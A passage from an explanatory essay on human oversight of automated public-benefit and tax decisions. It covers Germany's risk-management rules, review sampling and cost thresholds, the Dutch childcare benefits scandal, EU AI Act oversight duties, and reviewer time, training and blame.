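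The dignity argument supports a hearing more strongly than it supports a human signature. If an official clicks "approve" on a recommended refusal without reading the tenant's letter, the tenant gets no more respect than if the software had decided alone. Canada's rule for Level III requires a person to decide, but not to talk to her. If dignity is the reason for reserving late claims for a person, the law should require an official to consider what the tenant says and answer it. The case is stronger still for judges, whose work the preamble to the EU's AI Act says must remain human-driven.

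Holding someone responsible does not always require a person to handle each case either. In Finland, the formal decision to deploy a system makes an official responsible for every automated award. That seems adequate for arithmetic, because the official can check the formula once and answer for all its results. It is much less convincing for late claims, because nobody can check in advance whether each claimant will have a good reason for being late. Putting an official in every case can also lead to the wrong person being blamed, if the official had three minutes for the file and no way to see the fault in the software.

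Defenders of fixed rules rightly point out that human discretion can be very unequal. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared American immigration judges and found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Benefits decisions probably vary less, because asylum cases often depend on whether the judge believes the applicant. But suppose two officials at the benefits office each receive 200 late claims at random, and one accepts 60% while the other accepts 30%. About 60 tenants would lose their money because the stricter official handled their claim, whereas a fixed rule would have treated all the claims alike. Human involvement can also make results worse, as CNIL acknowledges.

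A rule treats people equally only in the respects its drafters considered. The 30-day limit applies equally to a tenant who spent the month in intensive care and one who forgot, which most people would not call fair. Fixed rules also repeat their mistakes. Income averaging under Robodebt was consistent, and students fared badly under it every time. If someone checks, however, a consistent mistake is easier to find and correct than hundreds of scattered ones.

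Neither argument holds for every decision. Where the law leaves no choice and the facts are agreed, officials mostly add delay and variation, so the office should let software calculate the award. Where the law entitles people to individual consideration, the office should reduce inconsistency by giving officials written guidance, having a second official recheck a sample of decisions, and comparing officials' acceptance rates. Removing their discretion would also remove the inconsistency, but it would deny the tenant that individual consideration.

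Legislators can reserve fewer decisions for officials by letting software make some favourable decisions but no unfavourable ones. For example, software could accept a late claim when hospital records confirm that the tenant was an inpatient, but only an official could refuse one. If 250 of the 400 late claims met this rule, officials would have 150 left and more time for each. Private employers often seem to automate the unfavourable decisions instead. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% of 1,000 British human resources and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

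A mistaken decision in a tenant's favour can still hurt her. If software grants a claim by mistake and the office notices a year later, she may owe thousands of pounds that she has already paid to her landlord. A statute that lets software grant claims on its own should therefore stop the office from recovering the money from a tenant who gave accurate information and could not reasonably have known about the error.

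## Which individual cases should go to a person

Where the law lets software decide housing benefit claims, officials can still check the claims that look doubtful, a random selection, every refusal, or the claims of tenants who ask for a review. Each method finds errors that the others miss. German tax law is a useful model because it requires a mixture of these methods.

### Germany's four conditions

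Germany has had legal rules for fully automated tax procedures since 1 January 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. Section 88(5) of its Fiscal Code lets tax offices use software to judge which returns need further investigation. The Code's term for this software is "risk management system", although the software does only a small part of risk management as defined in ISO 31000.

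Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by one German state's auditors, describes how software filters income tax returns. If the software finds nothing worth checking, it can issue the assessment without any official learning what was in the return. If it finds, for example, a figure far from last year's, it gives an official a note to follow up. Officials are normally expected to deal only with those notes.

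LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* (2021) reproduces an English translation of the section, which sets four minimum conditions:

- the system must select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively
- officials must review the cases that the filter sets aside
- officials must be able to choose other cases for comprehensive review
- the authorities must regularly check whether the system is meeting its objectives.

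Reviewing the cases that the filter flags catches the kinds of error that somebody anticipated. A taxpayer who has claimed the same invented travel costs every year will pass a filter that looks for changes, and only a random check is likely to find him. Letting officials select cases themselves makes use of knowledge that isn't in the data. An official might know that a local factory closed in March and notice a worker claiming the cost of commuting there until December. Regular evaluation catches faults in the filter. Without it, officials could correct the same mistake every year and never change the rule that lets it through.

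The same four conditions appear in the Code's official text of January 2025, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bekanntmachung der Neufassung der Abgabenordnung* (2025). Parliament amended the Code again on 22 December 2025, according to *Referentenentwurf Kassenpflicht* (2026), a draft law on cash registers. Institut für Digitalisierung im Steuerrecht's *Jahressteuergesetz 2026* (2026) lists further changes to the Code in the draft Annual Tax Act, so lawyers should check the Code's current wording before relying on it.

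Section 109(4) of the Code also lets software alone extend a filing deadline if a risk management system screens the case and there is no reason for an official to handle it. Extending a deadline is discretionary, so Finland's test would probably leave that decision to a person. But the German provision mentions only extensions, not refusals.

### What happened to the random cases

The Code does not define a "sufficient" number of random cases or a "comprehensive" review. Rhineland-Palatinate originally selected 3% of cases at random, then cut this to 2%, starting with the 2018 tax year, to match other states. Its tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so 2% is about 26,000 cases.

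The state's auditors examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found defects in the handling of 293, or 60%. The defects were errors in the tax itself or failures to establish the facts. Officials had made enquiries in only about one case in five and reviewed the random cases no more thoroughly than the rest. Auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had reported similar problems.

Careless review does more damage in a random sample than elsewhere, because an official who misses an error there not only leaves an assessment wrong but also gives the authority false evidence that its filter works. The federal and state groups that adjust the filter rely mostly on random cases, and Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz concluded that these groups could not be sure their data were reliable. The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before receiving training, and that it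 already saw signs of improvement.

Bavaria's finance ministry considered but rejected special teams to check the quality of random reviews. By November 2024 it had covered review quality in training and at a managers' conference. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a follow-up by Bavaria's audit office (ORH), accepts that the ministry has largely met the office's concerns. That seems generous, because the ministry reported training but not a lower rate of defects.

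A legislature that copies section 88(5) should therefore say what a comprehensive review involves. The auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate recommended that officials obtain the necessary documents, record their reasoning, and not ignore an item just because the sum is small or accept an explanation just because it sounds plausible.

It should also specify which errors the filter must detect. Section 85 of the Code tells authorities to prevent both understated taxes and unjust ones, but the auditors describe a filter that checks for risks of lost revenue. The defects they found had lowered tax bills by more than €184,000 and raised them by almost €9,000. A benefits filter that worked the same way would flag tenants who receive too much but miss those who receive too little.

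### The secrecy objection

Section 88(5) forbids the authorities from publishing details of the system if doing so could endanger consistent and lawful taxation. For example, if taxpayers knew that the filter ignored work expenses below €1,000, some would falsely claim €990.

While the law was still a draft, two judges, Lutter and Kreth (2015), argued in *Modernisierung Besteuerungsverfahren* that secret instructions and secret selection rules would shift too much power from the legislature to the executive. If officials never question claims below the invented €1,000 limit, for example, the tax authority has in effect created an allowance that parliament did not vote for.

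The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told parliament in 2016 that the secret part of the criteria should be as small as possible, because tax offices must still be able to work if the criteria leak. It added that applying the same criteria to everyone could stop officials from favouring or targeting individuals. Letting officials choose their own cases carries that risk, so an official who picks out a return, such as a neighbour's, should have to record why.

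Much of the system can be public without helping anyone cheat. A taxpayer who knows that the tax office checks 2% of returns at random still cannot tell whether it will check hers. The benefits office could publish its sampling rate, the share of claims it flags and the errors it finds in each group, and show the exact thresholds only to auditors and tribunals. It has even less reason to hide how it flags its own mistakes, since a tenant gains nothing by avoiding a check that would raise her award.

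### Counting what the flags miss

Suppose the benefits office flags 10,000 of its 100,000 claims for officials to review, including the 3,000 with conflicting income figures and the 400 late ones. The flagged claims contain 2,000 of the 4,000 errors, so one in five is wrong. The other 2,000 errors are among the 90,000 claims that no official sees. Officials will learn nothing about those claims from reviewing the flagged ones, however carefully they do it.

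A 1% random sample of the remaining claims is 900, and about 20 of them will probably be wrong. If officials find 20, the office can estimate the missed-error rate at 2.2%, with a 95% range of roughly 1.3% to 3.2%, or between about 1,100 and 2,900 missed errors a year. At 20 minutes each, checking the 900 claims takes 300 hours. To halve the width of the range, the office would need to check about four times as many claims.

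Correcting only 20 errors in 300 hours is slow, but some of the errors may share a cause. Suppose 8 of the 20 involve tenants whose second job is missing from the wage data. The best estimate is then that 800 of the 90,000 claims contain this error, although the true number could plausibly be from 350 to 1,600. Staff can search tax records for tenants with two employers, recalculate their awards and repair the data feed.

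This depends on the officials finding the errors in the sample. If they found only 6 of the 20, the office would report an error rate of 0.7% and might reduce its checks. Officials should therefore have more time for a sampled claim than for an ordinary one.

### When a review is worth its cost

Instead of choosing claims at random, an office can choose those most likely to be wrong. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a review with its cost:

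**Review the case when p × d × L > c.**

Review is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the probability that the decision is wrong, d is the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong decision, L is the loss that a wrong decision causes, and c is the cost of the review. Suppose an incorrect tax assessment causes a loss of €2,000, reviewers correct 60% of errors, and a review costs €25. Review is then worthwhile when p exceeds 25 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000), or about 2.1%. An official should look at a return with a 3% chance of error, because the expected benefit is €36. At 1%, the expected benefit is €12, which is less than the cost of the review.

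An average error at the benefits office costs £300. If reviewers there also correct 60% of errors and each review costs £9, the threshold is 5%. Flagged claims average 20%, so reviewing one has an expected benefit of £36. The others average 2.2%, so the expected benefit is only about £4. On these figures the office should review every flagged claim and, of the rest, only the random sample, which it needs to estimate p.

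A machine-learned model can supply a separate value of p for each claim. Computer scientists call it selective prediction when a system decides only the cases with a low estimated probability of error and refers the rest. C. K. Chow showed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) that the best policy is to refer every case whose probability of error exceeds a threshold set by the relative costs of errors and referrals. Researchers judge such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. The benefits office's flags reduce coverage from 100% to 90% and the error rate among automated decisions from 4% to 2.2%.

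Fixed-rule software produces no such probability. Robodebt's averaging produced a debt the same way whether or not a student owed money. For rules like that, the office has to estimate p by rechecking past cases of the same type.

### Where the rule goes wrong

A model's confidence score may be wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested image and text classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) and found that modern networks were often more confident than their accuracy justified. Suppose a tax model gives each return in a group a 1% chance of error when the true figure is 4%. The formula then values each review at €12 instead of €48, so nobody checks those returns. The authority can detect this by sorting returns into bands by confidence score and rechecking a random sample from each band. Guo and colleagues also found that a simple adjustment, based on cases the model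 had not trained on, corrected much of the overconfidence.

Uncertainty scores miss other errors because they are in the model's data. If the wage feed omits a tenant's second job, her record looks like those of thousands of tenants with one job, and nothing in it would raise the model's uncertainty score. A model can also become less accurate after launch. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) warn in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that this can happen when incoming data change, even while the computer system around the model appears to run normally. Uncertainty scores are therefore a poor substitute for random checks, even if they are much better at finding individual errors.

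The value of L is partly a judgement about what matters. Suppose the £300 average leaves out the 20 tenants who lose their homes. If the office values a lost home at £100,000, these losses add £2 million, or £500 for each of the 4,000 errors, so L rises to £800 and the threshold falls to 1.9%. If the lost homes are spread evenly among the errors, it is then worth reviewing all 90,000 unflagged claims, which would take 20 full-time staff. At £50,000 a home, the threshold is 2.7% and reviewing them all is not worthwhile, so the policy depends on a figure that nobody can establish precisely.

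An office should publish the figure it uses and show how the result changes with other figures. It can also set a higher L for claims in which someone could lose her home, which is usually more sensible than using one average for all claims. The formula does not apply to errors the office already knows about, which it must correct however small the sum.

Reviewers also change correct decisions into wrong ones. Let w be the chance that this happens to a correct decision, and suppose the loss is again L. The rule becomes p × d × L − (1 − p) × w × L > c. If reviewers wrongly change just 1% of correct tax assessments, the threshold in the German example rises from 2.1% to about 3.7%. This small rate has a large effect because most of the assessments they see are already correct. An authority that leaves w out will send officials too many cases, and some taxpayers will be worse off.

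Average results can hide harm to particular groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested models on five image and text datasets. Letting a model abstain from uncertain cases raised its average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining cases fell. This can happen when a model is confidently wrong about one group, because it abstains from other groups' difficult cases but still decides many of the cases it gets wrong in that group.

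The benefits office could have the same problem without noticing it. Suppose 9,000 of the 90,000 unflagged claims come from disabled tenants, and the software decides 540 (6%) of them wrongly. If it also decides 1,460 (1.8%) of the other 81,000 wrongly, the overall error rate is still 2.2%. A 1% sample would include only about 90 claims from disabled tenants, with five or six errors, so the office should sample more heavily from that group.

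### Choosing cases that a person can improve

Selective prediction picks out cases that are difficult for the software, but these may be just as difficult for an official. Suppose one claim has a 10% chance of error, and an official could almost certainly settle it by asking for a payslip, so d is 0.9. Another has a 15% chance of error, but the employer has closed and nobody has the records, so d is 0.1. At £300 an error, reviewing the first claim is worth £27 and reviewing the second is worth £4.50. An office that ranked them only by uncertainty would review the second claim before the first.

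Research on "learning to defer" tries to account for the reviewer's abilities. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained models to hand over cases based on how well the next decision-maker was likely to perform. In experiments with data on reoffending and health, the combined system could be more accurate and less biased than one that handed over cases based only on the model's uncertainty. However, the decision-makers in those experiments were simulated.

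Many of these methods also ignored the limited number of reviewers in an office. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that accounts for each reviewer's capacity and for the different costs of wrongly accusing and wrongly clearing someone. In fraud detection tests, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. The nine fraud analysts in each team were again synthetic, so the result shows that the method can work if real analysts have stable strengths that a model can learn.

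Medicine has stronger evidence. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) applied a deferral system to past breast-screening cases from the United Kingdom. Compared with the usual practice of having two clinicians read each scan, the system reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers. The study reconstructed these results from old records and did not test the system in working clinics.

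A benefits office would find it harder to get such results because it rarely learns which tenants it wrongly refused, whereas hospitals eventually learn which women had cancer. To train a deferral system, the office needs claims for which it knows the software's answer, an official's answer and the correct one. Its random sample can supply these if one official decides each claim and a more senior colleague then investigates it fully. At 900 claims a year, the software or the officials might change before the office had enough data. Most offices would do better to begin with simple flags and good sampling.

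### Reviewing every refusal

An office can also choose cases by outcome and have an official review every refusal before it takes effect. These reviews protect the people with the most to lose. The benefits office traced its 20 lost homes to outright refusals, so this rule might prevent some of those losses even where the software was confident.

The rule can miss many errors because it covers only outright refusals. Suppose the 2,000 errors outside the flags consist of 300 refusals, 1,200 awards that are too low and 500 that are too high. Reviewing every refusal can correct at most 300 of them. A tenant who should receive £150 a week but receives £90 has also lost money, yet the rule does not cover her case because the office classes the decision as an award. The office can catch some of these cases by counting a decision as adverse whenever it gives the tenant less than her own figures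 would have given her.

The rule can also fail when a refusal is called something else. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid and queues them for human review, but never rejects anyone. This design responds to a real danger. Nowak cites a scheme in Togo that ranked households using mobile-phone data and missed 53% of those who were eligible. But if the money runs out after 5,000 households, the one in position 9,000 receives nothing, possibly without anyone having read its file. Nowak trained the model on an artificial population, and the tests on real household surveys compared only scores, so they don't show whether reviewers working through the queue would notice such households. Officials should review a random selection from the bottom of the queue as well as the top.

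### Waiting for people to ask

The cheapest method is to review a decision only when the person affected objects. The Legal 500's *Germany Tax Disputes* (2025) explains that automated tax assessments in Germany have full legal effect, so taxpayers can appeal against them like any others. Colorado's new right to human review and the British safeguard for automated decisions also depend on a request.

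At the benefits office, 1,500 of the 2,000 missed errors leave tenants with less than they are owed. If one in ten of these tenants asks for a review, reviewers can correct at most 150 errors, which leaves 1,350 uncorrected. If reviewers correct only 60% of the errors they see, they will correct 90. The 500 tenants who received too much probably won't ask for a review, although some of them will later have to repay the excess.

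One in ten is a realistic guess for the share of people who appeal, judging by American health insurance. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older people. *Use of Prior Authorization in Medicare Advantage Exceeded 46 Million Requests in 2022* (2024), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 3.4 million requests for approval of treatment in 2022. Patients or their doctors appealed against 9.9% of these refusals, and 83.2% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Tenants usually have nobody like a doctor to appeal on their behalf, so a smaller share of them may appeal.

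That success rate does not mean that 83% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win by supplying a document that was missing the first time. The health department's Office of Inspector General took a random sample of 250 refused requests from a week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules (*Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, 2022). The two figures come from different years and measure different things, but the gap is large enough to show why an office cannot estimate its error rate from appeals.

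People who appeal also differ from those who do not. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) examined appeals against property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Black and Hispanic homeowners were less likely than white homeowners to appeal, less likely to succeed when they did, and received smaller reductions when they succeeded. Review on request can therefore make the tax system there less equal, even if it corrects every mistake in the cases people appeal.

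*The Appeal of Internal Review* (Cowan and Halliday, 2003) examines why people did not ask for a review after English councils refused them help with homelessness. Some did not know they could. Others doubted that the council would judge its own decision fairly, or were too worn out by the first application to start again. A clearer letter could help the first group but would do little for the others.

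People who request a review can still tell the office things that its own checks cannot find. A tenant may be the only person who knows that she left her second job in May, and her file may not show it. One successful request can also lead to many corrections if the office looks for other claims with the same fault. If the missing-job error affects 800 tenants and 80 ask for a review, the office could correct all 800. Officials did not use successful appeals against Robodebt in this way. The law should therefore require an office that loses or concedes a review to record the cause of the error, search for similar decisions and correct them without waiting for another request.

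## Designing the review so that a person can intervene

Officials at the benefits office receive a total of 10,900 claims a year from the flags and the random sample. The number of errors they correct depends on how long they have for each claim, what they can see, and what happens to them if they disagree with the software. The EU's AI Act regulates parts of this job, with one article for the supplier of the software and another for the office that uses it.

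### What the AI Act requires

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. They can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
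- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

Officials at the benefits office would need to know, for instance, that wage data can arrive a month late and that the feed misses some second jobs. They would also need to know whether a score of 0.7 means that 70% of such claims turned out to be wrong or only that the claim ranks above most others. The safe state after the software is stopped should keep existing payments going while staff take over new claims, because no official would dare to stop the software if that also stopped everyone's rent money.

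The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but people can know about a bias and still have it, and a warning doesn't give a busy official more time.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person misses 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%, but if the second person trusts the first, they will still miss 20%. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the worst harm.

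The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the benefits office, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The office must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them, and tell tenants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. But the Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and for benefits software neither article sets a minimum number of reviewers or a minimum time for each claim. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read the file, but an office short of money will probably interpret the phrase differently.

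These duties do not start until December 2027, but an authority can write them into its contracts and job descriptions now. It can do the same for fixed-rule software, which the Act will probably not cover.

### Three minutes or thirty

An official has about 1,400 hours a year for reviewing claims, after leave, training and meetings. At 30 minutes each, 10,900 reviews take 5,450 hours, or about four officials' time. At three minutes each, they take 545 hours, or about two-fifths of one official's time. A person reviews every claim in both arrangements, but can examine much less of it in three minutes than in 30.

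| Possible fault | What an official can do in 3 minutes | What an official can do in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wage data a month late | See that two income figures conflict | Ask for the latest payslip and recalculate the award |
| Missing second job | Very little, because the record looks complete | Compare bank statements with the declared wages, or phone the tenant |
| Late claim with a good reason | Count the days | Read the tenant's letter and check the dates she was in hospital |
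| Wrong rule in the program | Confirm that the program followed its own rule | Work out the award from the regulations |

The 30 minutes can be split up, since a tenant may take a week to find a payslip. Some claims also need less time than others. The EDPS observes in its paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), that checking whether a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Similarly, resolving a conflict between two wage figures should usually take less time than deciding whether a bereavement excuses a late claim.

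If an hour of an official's time costs £27, the longer reviews cost about £147,000 a year and the shorter ones about £15,000. The extra £132,000 is worth paying if it corrects about 440 more errors at £300 each. That seems likely, because the flagged claims contain 2,000 errors. But the office pays for the officials, and underpaid tenants receive much of the benefit, so a manager who looks only at the budget would choose the three-minute reviews.

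### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Officials need to know what to look for, even when they have enough time. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits service wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments of childcare benefit. About 583,000 households received the benefit, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. The way the service chose and reviewed applications was one of several causes of the scandal, along with very strict application of the law.

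From April 2013 to November 2019, a machine-learned model scored pending applications for childcare and rent benefits every month before payment. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05, and officials reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as staffing allowed. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reported that these officials received no information about why a score was high. A month later, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, confirmed that officials did not know why an application had been selected and added that they did not know its score either.

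Hiding the score has some merit, because an official cannot defer to a number she has not seen. But the service also hid the reason for the selection, so officials could not focus on the suspected fault. Suppose the model had selected a mother partly because her child's nursery was 12 kilometres from her home. An official who knew this could have asked her about the journey and perhaps closed the case. Instead, officials checked each application against the legal requirements and asked for documents if they found something wrong. If the parent did not send them, or the service did not record them properly, the service wrongly corrected the benefit. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment.

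Officials could also have used the reason to understand what kind of risk was involved. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as scoring the risk of inaccuracy, which is often a reason to help someone with a form. A parliamentary committee later found that the authorities had confused this risk with the risk of fraud.

The model also raised the risk score of people without Dutch nationality, until October 2018 for childcare benefit and until April 2019 for rent benefit. The data protection authority found this discriminatory. An official reading one file could hardly have noticed it. The benefits service later examined 2,400 files, half from the model and half from other checks, and found no reference to nationality in any of them.

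That examination was part of the service's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, and the service had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them. In the sample of 1,200 of these applications, 407 people did not fully answer a request for documents. The service sent only 115 of them a reminder, although the law required one before it stopped a payment. Of the 102 people who objected or asked for a revision, 65 succeeded. The researchers deliberately drew equal numbers from groups with different outcomes, so the sample's proportions do not describe all 93,000 applications.

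The study found no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly than applications from other checks. The evidence is much better for childcare benefit than for rent benefit, where the comparison group proved unsuitable. The service's own staff read the files, although two outside professors validated the work. If the finding is right, the reviews were poor no matter how an application reached the official. The people the model selected still suffered more from those reviews because they had to go through them. The service also trained the model on the results, so if an official cut a benefit because of a lost document, the model could have become more likely to select similar parents.

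In 2021 the service decided to test a different model on 500 rent benefit applications. The model looked for oddities such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession, which might mean the tenant did not know which figure to enter. Officials knew why the model had selected an application and told the applicant the reason.

### What the reviewer sees, and when

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for noticing a system's mistakes: the right information must be available, and the reviewer must spot it and interpret it correctly. Dutch officials lacked the right information. To act on a mistake, the reviewer also needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is practical in the circumstances. The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar, and the researchers tried it on four example settings. It is a useful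 checklist, but they did not test whether organisations that follow it make fewer mistakes.

One of their examples is software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore receives a warning when the sound or transcript is poor, and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. The benefits office could similarly warn officials when an employer's wage data are more than 30 days old. This would help them more than a general statement that the software may make mistakes.

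Officials also need the original records: both wage figures with their dates and sources, the tenant's own account, and the rule the software applied. An explanation of how the software reached its answer is a poor substitute for these records. The EDPS warns that explanations tend to cover routine cases and may not reveal a system's blind spots, and some experiments have found that a simple explanation makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. Button size and colour can also encourage haste. A large green "approve" button beside a small grey "change" button would make the software's answer look correct.

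The office must then decide whether to show the official the software's answer before or after she forms her own view. People who see an answer first may look mainly for evidence that fits it. The EDPS suggests that when a task is not urgent, the person should decide before seeing the software's answer, as some radiologists do when they read scans. This takes longer, and making officials redo arithmetic would waste their time. So the office could have the official settle the facts, such as which wage figure is correct, and let the software calculate the award from her answer. It would tell her at the start that the figures conflict, but hide the proposed award until she has recorded her finding.

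If her finding leads to a different award, a second official can review the claim. If this happened 1,500 times a year and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 500 hours, or just over a third of a post. When a tenant faces eviction the next day, the office should probably skip this step and show the official everything at once.

Some faults can't be seen on a screen that shows one claim at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the people who check individual outputs from those who watch the system's overall behaviour and those who enforce the legal rules, and want each group to be able to alert the others. An official who has seen five late wage records from the same employer in a week should know which analyst to tell. The analyst should tell the official what he found, because she will soon stop reporting problems if she hears nothing back.

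### Who may disagree, and at what cost

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Similarly, Robodebt staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets favoured volume over accuracy, and many processed the notices without a proper review.

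The benefits office should give the reviewing official written authority to override the software without a manager's permission. If only overrides need permission, the official can save herself trouble by agreeing with the software. Without that requirement, she might favour a friend or treat a claim differently than her colleagues would. To guard against this, a second official could check every award above a certain amount, whether or not the first had changed the software's answer.

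Rules about giving reasons can have the same effect. The EDPS suggests that an operator may have to explain why she rejects an output. Suppose each rejection requires a ten-minute note and each approval requires only a click. About two in every ten flags are wrong, so an official who finds both errors spends 20 minutes more than one who misses them. Asking for a short record of the facts checked in every claim would be better. At a minute each, these records would take about 180 hours a year. Some officials will use stock phrases, but a manager who sees "all checked" on 40 claims in a row will know which official to ask about them.

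These records also make it easier to interpret agreement between reviewers and the system. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the recommendations were good or officers had stopped questioning them.

An official who overrides the software takes personal responsibility for the new decision, while one who agrees with it can blame the software if something goes wrong. The office can reduce this imbalance by judging both on whether they checked the evidence. It should not set targets for higher or lower numbers of overrides, or mark officials down in appraisals for honest overrides that turn out to be wrong.

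### Training, rotation and a second reviewer

New reviewers should practise on claims that the software is known to have decided wrongly. The EDPS recommends teaching them how the system works and what their task is, showing them examples of failures, and explaining how to respond. At the benefits office, they could work through old claims with late wages or a missing second job before they see live ones. Where a decision involves discretion, they also need guidance on what makes a good answer.

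People forget their training if they never use it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers install a computer because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Gaube and colleagues add that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. An official who only corrects the software's answers may forget how to decide a claim, so the office could have each official decide a few claims a week from scratch.

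Officials' attention also fades when they rarely find errors. In the random sample, only about one claim in 45 contains an error, so an official who reviewed only those claims all day would find few. If the office mixes them with the flagged claims, about one in five of the claims she reviews will contain an error. Airport security goes further, using software that inserts images of imaginary threats among the X-rays of real bags and then shows the screener whether she caught them. The benefits office could similarly insert invented claims with known errors, as long as no real payment depended on them.

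The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to limit how long people serve as overseers, so that they do not come to share the interests of the supplier or the institution. Replacing them too often, however, would waste experience that takes months to acquire. With four reviewers, the office could replace one every six months, so that each served for two years and three always knew the work.

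A second reviewer can either check the first one's decision or assess the claim without seeing that decision. The second method is slower but keeps the two judgments independent. Suppose each official corrects 60% of errors and misses the rest at random. Two independent officials would then correct 84%. On the 10,000 flagged claims, adding the second official would produce 480 more corrections, worth £144,000, and take 5,000 more hours, costing £135,000. The £9,000 gain could easily disappear, because both officials will miss an error that leaves no trace in the file. The office should therefore reserve double review for claims in which a mistake could make someone lose her home.

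### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even though they may have had little control over what happened. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person nearest the system similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

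Suppose the benefits office allows three minutes per claim, and an official approves a refusal based on late wage data, so the tenant loses her home. An inquiry may well conclude that the official was careless, because her name is on the decision. The file will not contain the names of the manager who set the time limit or the supplier who knew that the data arrived late.

Sometimes the person blamed for a system's failure is the one the decision is about. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that patients as well as clinicians may become scapegoats for the failures of medical AI. In the Dutch case, the benefits service could label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refuse her a personal repayment plan. During some periods, a debt above a certain amount was enough for the label. The service applied it after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare selections, or about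 12%.

Operators can still be at fault under Elish's idea. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She had a duty to watch the road, but investigators also found that Uber's design had not done enough to ensure that she did. Blaming only her would have left that fault in place for the next driver.

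It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they could control. The supplier should answer for limitations it knew about and did not disclose. The manager who sets the staffing level should answer for the time officials have, and the person who approved the 30-day rule should answer for that rule. The reviewing official should answer only for errors she could have found and corrected with the evidence, time and authority she had. If she had the payslip, half an hour and the power to change the award, and she approved the award without reading it, she is responsible for the mistake. Working out who was at fault should not delay the tenant's money. The office owes her a correction either way and can investigate afterwards.

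Each responsibility needs one named person. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Before launch, the benefits office should write down the names and how much time and what evidence each reviewer will have. If it cannot give its officials enough time or evidence to change a wrong decision, it should tell tenants that the software decided their claims.

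## Testing whether human review corrects errors

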